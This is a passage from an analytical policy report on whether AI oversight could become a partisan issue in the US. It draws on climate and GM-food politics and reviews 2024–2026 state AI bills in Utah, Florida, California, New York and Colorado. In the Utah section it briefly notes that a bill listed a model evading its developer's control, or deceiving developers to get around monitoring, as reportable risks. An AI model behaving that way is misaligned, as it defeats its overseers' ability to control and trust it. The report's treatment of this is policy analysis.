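| 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 points |
| 2004 | 57 | 42 | 15 points |
| 2008 | 76 | 41 | 35 points |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 points |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 points |

Most of the Republican decline came between 2007 and 2010, when the share of Republicans who thought the effects of climate change had begun fell from 46 percent to 29 percent. Republican opinion has barely changed since, but the gap between the parties has kept growing because Democrats have become more certain.

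Republicans and Democrats also agreed less in 1997 than the first row suggests. They gave similar answers about whether the effects of global warming had begun, but 34 percent of Republicans and 23 percent of Democrats told Gallup that the news exaggerated the problem, and Democrats were 15 points more likely to expect a serious threat in their own lifetimes.

Voters' views on policy are just as far apart today. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans think the federal government is doing too little about climate change. That 56-point gap is more than twice the 22-point gap Annenberg found on regulating AI. The climate gap has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked in 2018, under presidents of both parties, so it doesn't reverse when the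 presidency changes parties, as the gap in trust in AI regulators did.

### How leaders divided over climate

Party leaders disagreed about climate change well before their voters did. McCright and Dunlap date the conflict to the early 1990s, when conservative foundations and think tanks began to challenge climate science in response to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Oil and coal companies paid for some of this work. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders attacked mainstream climate scientists and promoted a few dissenting ones.

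The dispute then subsided. After governments agreed at the Kyoto conference in December 1997 on a treaty to cut emissions, many fossil fuel companies stopped attacking the science, though ExxonMobil did not. Climate change barely came up in the 2000 presidential campaign. George W. Bush's administration revived the dispute by challenging the science from inside the government, and media attention grew from 2004. In 2007 Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his climate campaigning.

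Even then the outcome wasn't settled. According to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016), Barack Obama and his Republican opponent, John McCain, held nearly identical positions on climate in 2008. In spring 2008, Dunlap wrote that it would be interesting to see whether McCain's greener stance moved Republican voters. It had no visible effect. By March 2009 the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun had fallen by about 11 points. The share of Democrats fell by about 8 points in the same year, so something that affected everyone, perhaps the recession, probably caused much of the decline. By the 2010 elections, McCright and Dunlap write, scepticism about climate change had become a litmus test for Republican candidates.

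One nominee's agreement could not undo fifteen years of contrary signals. Similarly, a single Republican who sponsors an AI safety bill may not change much if most of the party's other leaders take the opposite position.

### What the Senate agreed on in 1997

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto climate conference, the Senate voted on the Byrd-Hagel resolution, named after Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against, with five senators not voting. The parties' agreement in this vote did not predict their later division over climate.

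Under the resolution, any treaty would have to bind developing countries such as China on the same timetable as rich ones and avoid serious harm to the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so the vote was a credible warning to President Bill Clinton's negotiators.

The sponsors disagreed about whether the evidence showed a problem. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel said that scientists had not come close to establishing that there was a problem, and that nobody should design a solution until they had. Byrd said that human activity was probably warming the planet and that the evidence justified "taking some action and taking it now." He wanted China in the treaty because he thought it would fail otherwise.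 Hagel cited China's absence as one of several reasons to reject the whole approach, and he also worried about a United Nations body controlling American industry.

Byrd told his colleagues that some of those who had signed the resolution "may have differing views about the treaty", and that they agreed only on the two conditions. Another supporter pointed out in a later speech in the Congressional Record that the resolution contained nothing about the science of global warming. The Record also shows that within days of the vote, a senator returned to the floor to dispute what John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat who took part in the debate, had told the Senate about past temperatures.

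Some of the unity came from local interests. Byrd's state, West Virginia, mined coal, and so did Kentucky, whose Democratic senator Wendell Ford warned that miners would lose their jobs. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of labour unions, opposed a treaty that left out developing countries, as did manufacturers and farmers. These Democrats voted with Republicans because of their states' interests, and their party's position changed as such senators retired or lost their seats.

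The vote showed that a treaty without China had no chance in the Senate, but not that senators agreed about whether the climate was changing, or that they would accept limits on emissions if China did too. A lopsided vote is a poor forecast of later votes because sponsors who want a large majority write a text that covers only what everyone already accepts. The next bill may depend on the disagreements they left out.

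In 2005 Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat, reminded colleagues that the Senate had voted unanimously in 1997 against going forward with Kyoto, while asking them to endorse mandatory limits on emissions. The Senate approved his amendment, according to the American Institute of Physics, but like the 1997 vote, it was only a statement of opinion.

The Senate's 99–1 vote against the AI moratorium has the same weakness, because some senators wanted strict rules for AI companies and others wanted only to protect their states' powers.

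### Why more information did not close the gap

McCright and Dunlap used ten Gallup telephone polls, conducted each March from 2001 to 2010, with 1,000 to 1,060 adults in each. A growing gap between the parties could reflect a change in who belonged to each one. For instance, if religious voters had moved to the Republicans, the party's average view would have shifted without anyone changing their mind. The two sociologists therefore estimated the effect of party while holding constant political ideology, education, income, age, sex, race, churchgoing and sympathy for the environmental movement. They then tested whether that effect grew from year to year.

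The gap between Democrats and Republicans widened on all four questions in the study. Its coefficients imply that a Democrat's odds of believing that warming had begun were about 1.2 times those of an otherwise similar Republican in 2001, and about 4.6 times in 2010.

The division was wider among people with a college degree. Among Democrats, 79 percent of those with a degree and 59 percent of those without one thought that warming had begun. Among Republicans, the figures were 45 and 40 percent. The division was also wider among people who felt they understood global warming very well. Democrats in this group were more likely than other Democrats to think warming had begun, by 79 to 62 percent, but Republicans in it were less likely than other Republicans to think so, by 37 to 44 percent.

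McCright and Dunlap's explanation is that people learn about a disputed subject from leaders and news outlets they already trust. Republicans who followed climate change closely in those years heard more from critics of climate science. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that voters rely on trusted sources most when the science is far beyond what they can check themselves.

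Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news were more doubtful about climate change than those who didn't, but that following the news had no effect on their doubts about evolution. He also compared periods and countries and ran an experiment, and found that conservatives' views on climate changed with the messages they heard. In the 1990s, politically attentive conservatives had trusted climate scientists. Doubts about evolution must come from somewhere else, presumably religion, and political leaders have little influence over them. Few Americans have such deep convictions about AI testing, so their opinions on it are more likely to follow political leaders, as conservatives' opinions on climate did.

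Pollsters could look for early signs of a party split over AI by comparing the partisan gap among people who follow AI news closely with the gap among people who don't. If the gap is much wider among those who follow it closely, party cues are probably spreading, even if the overall gap has not yet changed.

### Cues from the party people dislike

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became sceptical of climate change more because of messages from Democrats than because of messages from Republican leaders. They call the Democratic messages out-group cues, meaning signals from a party the listener doesn't belong to.

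The two political scientists combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014, and for each year from 1986 to 2014. They then used a computer to search news coverage for messages about climate from each party's leaders, and compared the two series. According to Big Think's summary, scepticism among Republican voters rose after Democratic messages in favour of climate science increased, but changes in opinion did not predict changes in the messages. If Democrats had only been responding to growing scepticism, the scepticism would have come first.

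An experiment with about 3,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, supported the same conclusion. Respondents read a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat, and some became more sceptical after seeing the cue.

A Republican with no firm view on climate change might see Gore on television calling for urgent action. The viewer may know little about carbon dioxide but already dislikes Gore, and so concludes that climate action is probably another Democratic plan to raise taxes. This can happen without any Republican politician speaking against it. Affective polarization should make the reaction stronger, because the more people dislike the other party, the more likely they are to reject what its politicians support.

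Democrats can react the same way. Big Think notes that earlier research found a similar effect before the Iraq War, when Democratic leaders were sending mixed messages.

Quarterly data over 14 years give only 56 points in time, and a third factor could have driven both series. For example, a climate bill in Congress would bring speeches from Democrats and also a lobbying campaign from oil companies, and Republicans might be responding to the campaign rather than the speeches. The experiment addresses that objection, but its participants were people who do paid tasks online, who are not typical of the country, and reading one statement is very different from following the news for years.

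The sharpest disagreement is over how much the industry's misinformation is to blame. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula argue that there is little evidence that it directly reached the public or influenced it much. George Marshall, founder of the British climate communication group Climate Outreach, replied that oil companies and libertarian think tanks had still helped make the partisan split possible, because they supplied a confident story while scientists offered dry and careful ones. Both accounts may be right, because a Republican who wanted to reject Gore's conclusion out of dislike for him would still need a reason to give, and the think tanks offered many.

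In *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, Marshall also complains that campaigners on his own side tied climate change to every other progressive cause, which gave people who didn't share those causes the impression that the subject wasn't for them.

Applied to AI, the finding suggests that if Democrats use their new majorities to campaign loudly for AI safety, they may win votes for a bill but lose Republican voters who already agreed with it. Trump's reviews of new models could likewise put off Democrats who had wanted such reviews. Neither party can avoid this risk by keeping quiet, because passing a law requires arguing for it.

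### Why genetically modified food stayed out of party politics

Genetically modified crops, whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, spread across American farms from the mid-1990s. In 2016 Pew found that about four in ten Americans thought food from these crops was worse for their health than other food, though most scientists disagreed. The shares among Democrats and Republicans were nearly the same. No party took up the cause, even though the subject was technical, people distrusted the industry, and a large minority was worried.

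Industry also spent money to fight regulation of genetically modified food. In 2012 Californians voted on whether to require labels on it. Seed and food companies spent about $46 million against the measure, roughly five times what its supporters spent, and it narrowly failed. Vermont then passed a labelling law, due to take effect in July 2016, and the companies asked Congress to override it.

The fight over state labelling laws for genetically modified food closely resembles the one over state AI laws, but it ended in a deal between the parties. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, led the Senate's agriculture committee and wrote a bill that replaced the state laws with a weaker national disclosure rule. The Senate passed it 63 to 30, the House passed it 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it.

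Resistance also came from both parties. Bernie Sanders defended Vermont's law. Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, fought for labels on genetically modified salmon, which threatened her state's fishing industry. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had taken on the seed company Monsanto in court, was a Democrat for most of his career and became Trump's health secretary in 2025. Voters who looked to politicians for guidance would have found supporters and critics in each party, so they would have had no party line to adopt.

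Several things probably kept genetically modified food from becoming a party issue. Farm states elect politicians from both parties, so the industry had supporters in both and no reason to favour one. Labels cost shoppers almost nothing. The subject also didn't fit the parties' usual positions, because suspicion of big business was a reason to oppose the food and trust in scientists was a reason to accept it. After 2016 there was little left to fight about, since Congress had passed a labelling law that most people could accept or ignore.

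Comparing two cases can't isolate a cause. Climate policy would change how a whole economy uses energy, while the dispute over genetically modified food was mostly about labeling. The parties might have stayed out of the food dispute because it was small.

### How AI compares

The table sets AI oversight beside the two older issues.

| | Climate change | Genetically modified food | AI oversight |
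|---|---|---|---|
| Industry money | Mostly helped one side of politics | Went where the votes were, in both parties | Rival networks, each backing both parties |
| Costs people can see | Fuel prices, power bills, mining jobs | Almost none | Few from testing models; power bills and noise from data centres |
| Party leaders' stands | Opposed from the 1990s, and firmly by 2010 | No lasting opposition | Opposed on state laws and data centres, mixed on testing |
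| Links to older quarrels | Taxes, regulation, national sovereignty | Weak, and divided both parties | Regulation, bias, China, distrust of technology companies |

In its political funding, AI looks more like genetically modified food than climate change, since its rival networks funded candidates in both parties. By contrast, critics of the oil companies say the companies spent years funding think tanks that supplied one party with arguments. AI companies could start doing the same if they came to see one party as hopeless, and the midterm results may tempt some of them to see the Democrats that way.

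The role of visible costs is less clear for AI. Voters would not notice any cost from a rule that makes a few rich companies test their models, so no equivalent of Kentucky's miners is likely to mobilise against it. Data centres are the exception, but their costs to voters come from construction rather than regulation, so the people who bear them favour restrictions, whereas in climate politics the people who bore visible costs usually opposed them.

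AI has come to resemble climate change most in the stands that leaders take. But by the mid-1990s Republican leaders in Congress were disputing that there was a climate problem, whereas in 2026 a Republican president ordered tests of AI models and Republican senators negotiated over a power to block unsafe ones. Republicans who look to their leaders hear that AI can be dangerous, even if they also hear that states shouldn't regulate it.

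The links to older disputes are the most worrying part. Hagel objected in 1997 that Kyoto would destroy jobs, give China an advantage and give foreigners power over American companies. Opponents of slowing AI down make the first two arguments today, and Republican voters are already less supportive than Democrats of coordinating AI rules with other countries. An international treaty on AI, which many safety advocates want, would invite the same fight.

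### Whether advocates can keep AI safety out of party politics

Some advocates of AI safety think that preventing a party divide is urgent. In the worst case, they argue, a party that opposed safety rules as a matter of identity would eventually govern and might remove protections just when AI was most dangerous. They offer gun laws as a warning. Until the 1970s, officials and experts mostly discussed guns in practical terms, as a matter of crime prevention. The National Rifle Association concentrated on marksmanship and hunting until 1977, when members who wanted it to fight for gun rights took control of its annual meeting in Cincinnati. Guns became a matter of identity, and state laws diverged. Some states now let people carry a gun without a permit, while others let judges order guns taken from people they consider dangerous.

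These advocates suggest having experts from different political camps issue joint statements, holding regular briefings for both parties, and letting AI companies report accidents to a confidential database, as pilots do with near misses. They hope shared facts would make it harder for each party to give its own version of events. They also want to keep their distance from campaigners against bias in AI, without appearing to oppose them, because many people already associate that cause with the left.

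The climate evidence supports some of this. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that who delivers a message matters a great deal, and Idaho's legislators reached agreement once they stopped arguing about racial bias. Relying on shared facts is harder to defend, because the conclusions of scientific reports on climate became firmer throughout the 2000s while the parties moved apart, and the best-educated people were the most divided. Keeping a distance from other campaigners also has a drawback, since unions, churches and civil rights groups helped to defeat the moratorium.

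The gun comparison is also weaker evidence than the people who make it might like. They concede that most people in both parties still support some gun laws, such as keeping guns from people under a restraining order for domestic violence. A party divide over AI might similarly leave a few basic rules in place. Whether those rules would be enough depends on how much oversight advanced AI needs, and people who worry about advanced AI disagree widely on this.

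Others think the effort is hopeless because AI will divide people along existing party lines. They argue that office workers, professionals and students, who lean Democratic, stand to lose their jobs or the value of their degrees, while business owners and manual workers, who lean Republican, will get cheaper labour and cheap legal or medical advice. They say safety advocates should therefore stop trying to look neutral and join left-wing groups early, while they can still influence what those groups demand.

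A small part of that forecast has begun to come true. Bloom and Makridis found that Republicans' and Democrats' fears of losing a job to AI began to diverge only in early 2026, and most Republicans still want more regulation of AI. An advocate who had joined the left in 2025, believing that the right could not be won over, would have given up Republican allies who helped defeat the moratorium. The forecast also assumes that manual workers will think AI benefits them, but they may not if robots improve.

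The climate divide was not inevitable either. In several other rich democracies, conservative parties accept climate science and have passed laws to cut emissions. American politicians and campaigners made choices that divided the parties, and some of them could have chosen differently. John McCain supported a cap on emissions when he ran for president in 2008, and later Republicans could have kept that position.

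### What one party can pass alone

Partisan issues can also lead to laws, because a party that is identified with an issue has a reason to act on it when it wins. In 2022 Democrats won full control of the state governments of Minnesota and Michigan. Within about a year both states had passed laws requiring carbon-free or clean electricity by 2040, which they had not done during years of divided government. Congress passed its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022 with no Republican votes.

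Those who make this case can point out that the 1997 resolution that united the Senate cut no emissions, and that an AI oversight rule weak enough to please everyone may achieve just as little.

But the other party can undo such laws. The tax and spending act of July 2025, from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium, cut back many of the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits for clean energy. State laws have been safer, because a party that wins a state decisively tends to keep it.

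States may have more power over AI than over the climate. Minnesota can clean up only its own power stations, while a California rule on testing covers models that people use in every state. The three states with laws on frontier developers, California, New York and Illinois, all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed them, and their rules reach the largest American companies. This reach makes one-party lawmaking more effective for AI than it was for climate, but it also makes federal preemption a greater threat. Congress could override all three laws with a single act, and Republicans would find it easier to vote for that act if they had come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

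## When leaders weaken AI rules that their own voters support

Leaders in both parties have blocked, narrowed or delayed AI rules that members of their own party wrote. If voters forgive their own side for weakening oversight, it should be visible in these episodes. But a leader who stays popular after weakening a rule has been forgiven only if voters wanted the rule, knew what the leader had done, and still supported the leader when they had a chance to respond.

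### The White House and Utah's safety bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who once worked in sales at Google, introduced a bill called HB 286 in January 2026. The text, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), placed most duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model using 10^26 or more computing operations. These companies would have had to:

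- publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, meaning the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage
- publish a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users
- publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model
- report safety incidents to the state within 15 days

The bill dealt directly with human control of AI. It listed a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. Companies would also have had to report a model that deceived them to get around monitoring, if the deception made a catastrophe more likely. Fines could have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state could not have stopped a company from releasing a model.

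A House committee voted 8–0 for the bill on 27 January, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). White House officials then urged Fiefia several times not to move it forward but offered no change that would satisfy them, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. On 12 February they wrote in a one-sentence memo, White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that the bill was "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but they gave no reason. The bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate said the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when KUER (2026), a Utah radio station, asked.

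The memo did not halt the bill, because the House had already set it aside on 5 February, a week earlier. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, shows that the House dropped it on 6 March and that it never reached the Senate. The private calls may have begun before 5 February, so the White House could still have caused the delay. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Schultz, a Republican, said he understood the administration's concerns about states making rules that touch on national security. He promised to advance another Fiefia bill, on chatbots that simulate relationships. That bill passed the House but also died on 6 March, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), so AI bills in Utah could fail for reasons other than White House opposition.

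### Whether Utah Republicans objected

Most Utah Republicans seem to have wanted rules of this kind. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) of more than 500 voters, 63 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI. The institute, a conservative research group, opposes preemption. Fiefia's own announcement, published in Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, put support for HB 286 at 90 percent, though that figure probably partly reflects how the pollster described the bill. A poll by the Sutherland Institute (2026), a Utah think tank, also found broad support for regulation, but voters thought parents, technology companies and schools had more responsibility than government for keeping children safe.

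Voters who want AI regulated may also not want Utah to do it. In May, Politico's *Poll* found that only 13 percent of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. But when asked who should set the rules, 59 percent chose the federal government and 24 percent chose the states. A Republican among the 59 percent could want strict rules and still agree with the White House about HB 286.

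The White House did face criticism from its own side. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, defended the bill as measured. Politico reported irritation among Trump's supporters, some of whom blamed Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, for an approach friendly to large technology companies. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online asked state leaders to revive the bill.

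On 23 June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia had spoken openly about his dispute with the administration and attacked AI super PACs' spending. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the week's primaries suggested that challenging the industry was not politically toxic.

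That is a fair reading, but it does not show that Republicans punished anyone for killing HB 286. The bill died in the House, and McCay sat in the Senate. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) gives other reasons for his defeat, including the cost of living, his bill to subsidize professional hockey in Salt Lake City and his effort to change the state flag. Fiefia told the newspaper that he heard most about affordability, growth and protecting children online. The Senate president, Stuart Adams, lost his primary the same night, and *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (Ballard, 2026) traces his loss partly to a data centre, not to AI safety.

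The primary does show that a Republican can defy Trump's White House on AI and still win easily among Republican voters, and other state legislators may notice. Fiefia has said he will keep working on AI in the Senate, and Broadband Breakfast lists him among 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter in June opposing the proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. Trump was not on the ballot, so Utah Republicans who disliked the memo had no direct way to hold him responsible for it.

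### A governor against a speaker in Florida

In Florida, Republican leaders disagreed publicly. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an "AI Bill of Rights" that would have barred companion chatbots from talking to minors without a parent's consent and required the bots to remind users that they are not human. Companies that broke the rules would have had 45 days to fix the problem before facing fines of $50,000 (Caputo, 2026, *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*). The bill was mainly about consumers and children, and it did not require anyone to test frontier models.

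The Florida Senate passed the bill on 4 March 2026 with only two votes against, both from Republicans. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to bring it to a vote. He said his chamber and the White House were "on the same page" in wanting the federal government to handle AI. Caputo (2026) later reported in *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* that the Trump administration had contacted Perez to discourage the bill.

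DeSantis tried again in a special session in April. The Senate passed the bill 37–1 (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). Perez again declined to take it up, this time because nobody had filed a bill before the session began. DeSantis accused the House of caving to "Big Tech" (Axios, *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills*, 2026).

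Perez may have been motivated less by AI than by his long feud with DeSantis. The Miami Herald reported that the House sidelined the governor's vaccine bill on the same day. If Perez wanted to deny DeSantis a victory, he had a reason to block almost anything the governor asked for.

Few Florida voters could respond. Only people in Perez's Miami district could ever vote for him, and a new speaker replaced him after the November election. DeSantis could not run for a third consecutive term. The nearest thing to a statewide test was the August primary for governor. Representative Byron Donalds won it with about 48 percent of the vote, ahead of Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins with 25 percent, according to Wheeler, in *Byron Donalds Cruises To Victory In Fight To Succeed DeSantis*. Donalds had received $5 million from a super PAC that favours the AI industry. But he also had Trump's endorsement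 and had not blocked the bill himself, so his victory is weak evidence of what voters thought about it.

Florida's Republicans also received conflicting cues from their party's leaders, so they could support or oppose state AI rules without going against their party. The governor and nearly all Republican state senators wanted rules, while the speaker and the president preferred to leave AI to Washington.

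The new speaker, Sam Garrison, has since urged the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent. The House had deferred to the federal government for the previous two years (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*). Garrison may be responding to voters, or he may disagree with Perez.

### What Democratic governors removed

Democratic governors have also weakened AI rules, but they have usually agreed to a milder law rather than leaving no law at all. The table compares what Democratic legislatures first passed with what later replaced it.

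| State | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (2024): a duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits | SB 53 (2025): published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no required shutdown ability or outside audits |
| New York | RAISE Act (June 2025): no release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Amended RAISE Act: published safety plans and incident reports; no ban on release; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
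| Colorado | 2024 act: a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, yearly impact assessments | 2026 act: notices, record-keeping and, in some cases, a person's right to have a human review a decision |

#### California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had written it for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom objected that smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. He also worried that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

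Democrats disagreed about the veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and several other California Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, while Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of large corporations. Democrats controlled the legislature but did not try to override Newsom. We can infer little from this about how strongly they felt, because California legislators have not overridden a governor for more than four decades.

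Newsom may not have defied his own voters either. The AI Policy Institute, which favours strict rules, found large majorities for SB 1047, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more voters against it than for it. The two groups' polls described the bill differently, and few people knew enough about it to correct the description.

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to write a report on frontier AI, and Wiener used its recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since January 2026. It requires large companies that train the most capable models to publish safety plans, but it drops the earlier bill's requirement that they be able to shut their models down. That loss matters most for human control, because a safety plan only describes what a company intends to do. Still,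 SB 53 gave California its first law on frontier safety, and Axios reported that Fiefia's bill in Utah echoed it. The Republican White House called the Utah bill unfixable, although its duties were close to those a Democratic governor had accepted as a compromise.

Newsom has not faced voters since the veto, because California limits governors to two terms. His approval rating is a poor measure of how voters reacted. The veto came five weeks before a presidential election and three months before severe wildfires in Los Angeles, and either event would have hidden any small effect of the veto on his rating. If he runs for president in 2028, Democratic primary voters will have their first real chance to respond.

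#### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace much of the text with language closer to SB 53. She signed the act in December after its sponsors agreed to amend it in the new year. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the resulting law makes developers disclose their risk assessments and plans for reducing risks.

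The amended act removes the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, the part that came closest to giving the state a say over release. But it keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New Yorkers, unlike Californians, could respond at the polls in 2026. Antonio Delgado, Hochul's lieutenant governor, launched a primary challenge against her, but he did so before she negotiated the changes and withdrew early in the year, so his campaign is not a sign of anger over AI. The primary that Alex Bores, a sponsor of the act, lost to Micah Lasher doesn't show whether voters were angry either. Lasher had also co-sponsored the act, according to Axios, so Democrats in that district had no leading candidate to punish for weakening it.

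#### Colorado

Colorado shows how a law can lose force without one decisive vote. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's broad AI act in May 2024 despite doubts about it. In August 2025 he called a special session, where legislators failed to agree on changes and instead delayed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was concerned about the cost to businesses and to state and local governments.

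Trump's December 2025 order named only one state, Colorado. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to overturn the state's act, the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked Colorado from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026). Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement based on advice from a group that Polis had convened. Polis signed it on 14 May.

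Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. Its replacement starts on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law drops the requirements for a risk-management programme and impact assessments. Companies must still give notices and keep records, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

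The amended law keeps human oversight mainly as an individual right. People who receive an adverse decision, such as a refused loan, can correct wrong information about themselves and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider the decision. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, points out that many industries are exempt and only the attorney general can enforce the law. EPIC also notes that Polis publicly supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which aligned him with Republican leaders against most of his own party.

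Polis was in his last term, so he faced no election afterwards. Colorado Democrats would also have struggled to decide whom to blame, since they could reasonably hold Trump, Polis or the legislature responsible. The new law had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and one of its sponsors, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had sponsored the original. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor.

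### Compromise or forgiveness

Some supporters of AI oversight had good reasons to accept the weaker laws. A strict law protects nobody if a court blocks it, and a company may follow a clear duty to publish its safety plan more reliably than a vague duty to take reasonable care. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. A Democrat who supported both bills and still approves of Newsom may have decided that it was worth getting part of what they wanted.

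That defence is harder to make for the Republican episodes, because Utah and Florida ended up without the rules. Republicans there could say that Washington should act instead, and Trump ordered federal reviews of frontier models in June. But those reviews began months after the Utah bill died, and the White House had not offered them in exchange. They also include none of the child protections in either bill.

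The parties are hard to compare. Democrats control California, New York and Colorado and passed more ambitious rules there, so their governors had more to weaken. Republicans in Utah and Florida stopped their bills earlier. Five states are also too few to show that one party's voters are more forgiving than the other's, especially since none is a clear case of voters who knew what their leader had done and had a chance to object.

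### Why low attention can look like loyalty

A leader's approval rating depends on how many people hear about a decision as well as on how they judge it. The fall in approval among the leader's own voters can be written as:

fall = share who wanted the rule × share of them who heard it was weakened × share of those who withdraw their support

Suppose a governor vetoed an AI rule that 70 percent of the governor's party wanted. If 10 percent of those supporters heard about the veto, and 30 percent of those who heard stopped approving of the governor, approval within the party would fall by 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 2.1 points. Most polls could not distinguish that drop from chance. If all of the rule's supporters had heard about the veto and the same share had stopped approving, approval would have fallen by 21 points.

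The same 2.1-point fall in approval would appear if everyone had heard about the veto but only 3 percent of those who wanted the rule withdrew their support. Only this second case would be strong evidence of partisan tolerance, because 97 percent of those who wanted the rule would have stayed loyal despite knowing about the veto. In the first case, 90 percent of them hadn't heard about it.

The first case is probably closer to the truth for AI. In the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, more than half of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute, even though it was national news and involved the defence secretary. Far fewer people are likely to have heard about a veto in Sacramento or a procedural motion in the Utah House. Even those who did would have needed to know which provisions had been removed. Someone who reads that Hochul signed an AI safety law would naturally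 assume that she had strengthened oversight, which is true compared with having no law.

The people who do hear about these decisions follow politics more closely than most voters, so they tend to be more loyal to their party, which would make them slower to punish its leaders. But those who follow AI policy in particular may care about it enough to put it ahead of party. So the reactions of people who hear about these decisions are an unreliable guide to what other voters would do if they knew.

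Looking only at vetoes and blocked bills also makes voters seem more tolerant of weakened rules than they are. A governor who expects a backlash will usually sign the bill, so leaders tend to weaken the rules they think voters will not miss. In Utah, the House majority leader moved to set aside a technical bill on frontier models, while the speaker promised to advance the companion chatbot bill, which parents could easily understand.

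Better polling could show whether voters accept a leader's weakening of an AI rule or just don't know about it. A pollster could ask a governor's voters whether they wanted the rule and whether they knew what had happened to it, then ask for their opinion of the governor. If those who knew and objected still approved of the governor almost as much as everyone else did, they had plausibly forgiven the governor, though some would have kept their support because they cared more about other issues. Red-state voters told Toscano and Stone that they would turn against Republicans who backed preemption, but they can do so only after learning where a candidate stands.

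A primary rival has good reason to tell voters that a governor removed a safety requirement, and the AI super PACs have enough money to repeat it. Fiefia did something similar in Utah by making the pressure on him part of his campaign. None of the leaders who weakened the rules in these five states has yet faced a well-funded challenger from their own party who campaigned mainly on that.

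## Experiments on whether voters follow or punish their own party

Researchers can't know from a governor's approval rating whether voters forgave a veto or never heard about it. In an experiment, they can tell every participant what a politician did and randomly vary the details. They can also test separately whether voters adopt their party's position and whether voters who disagree with the party vote for it anyway.

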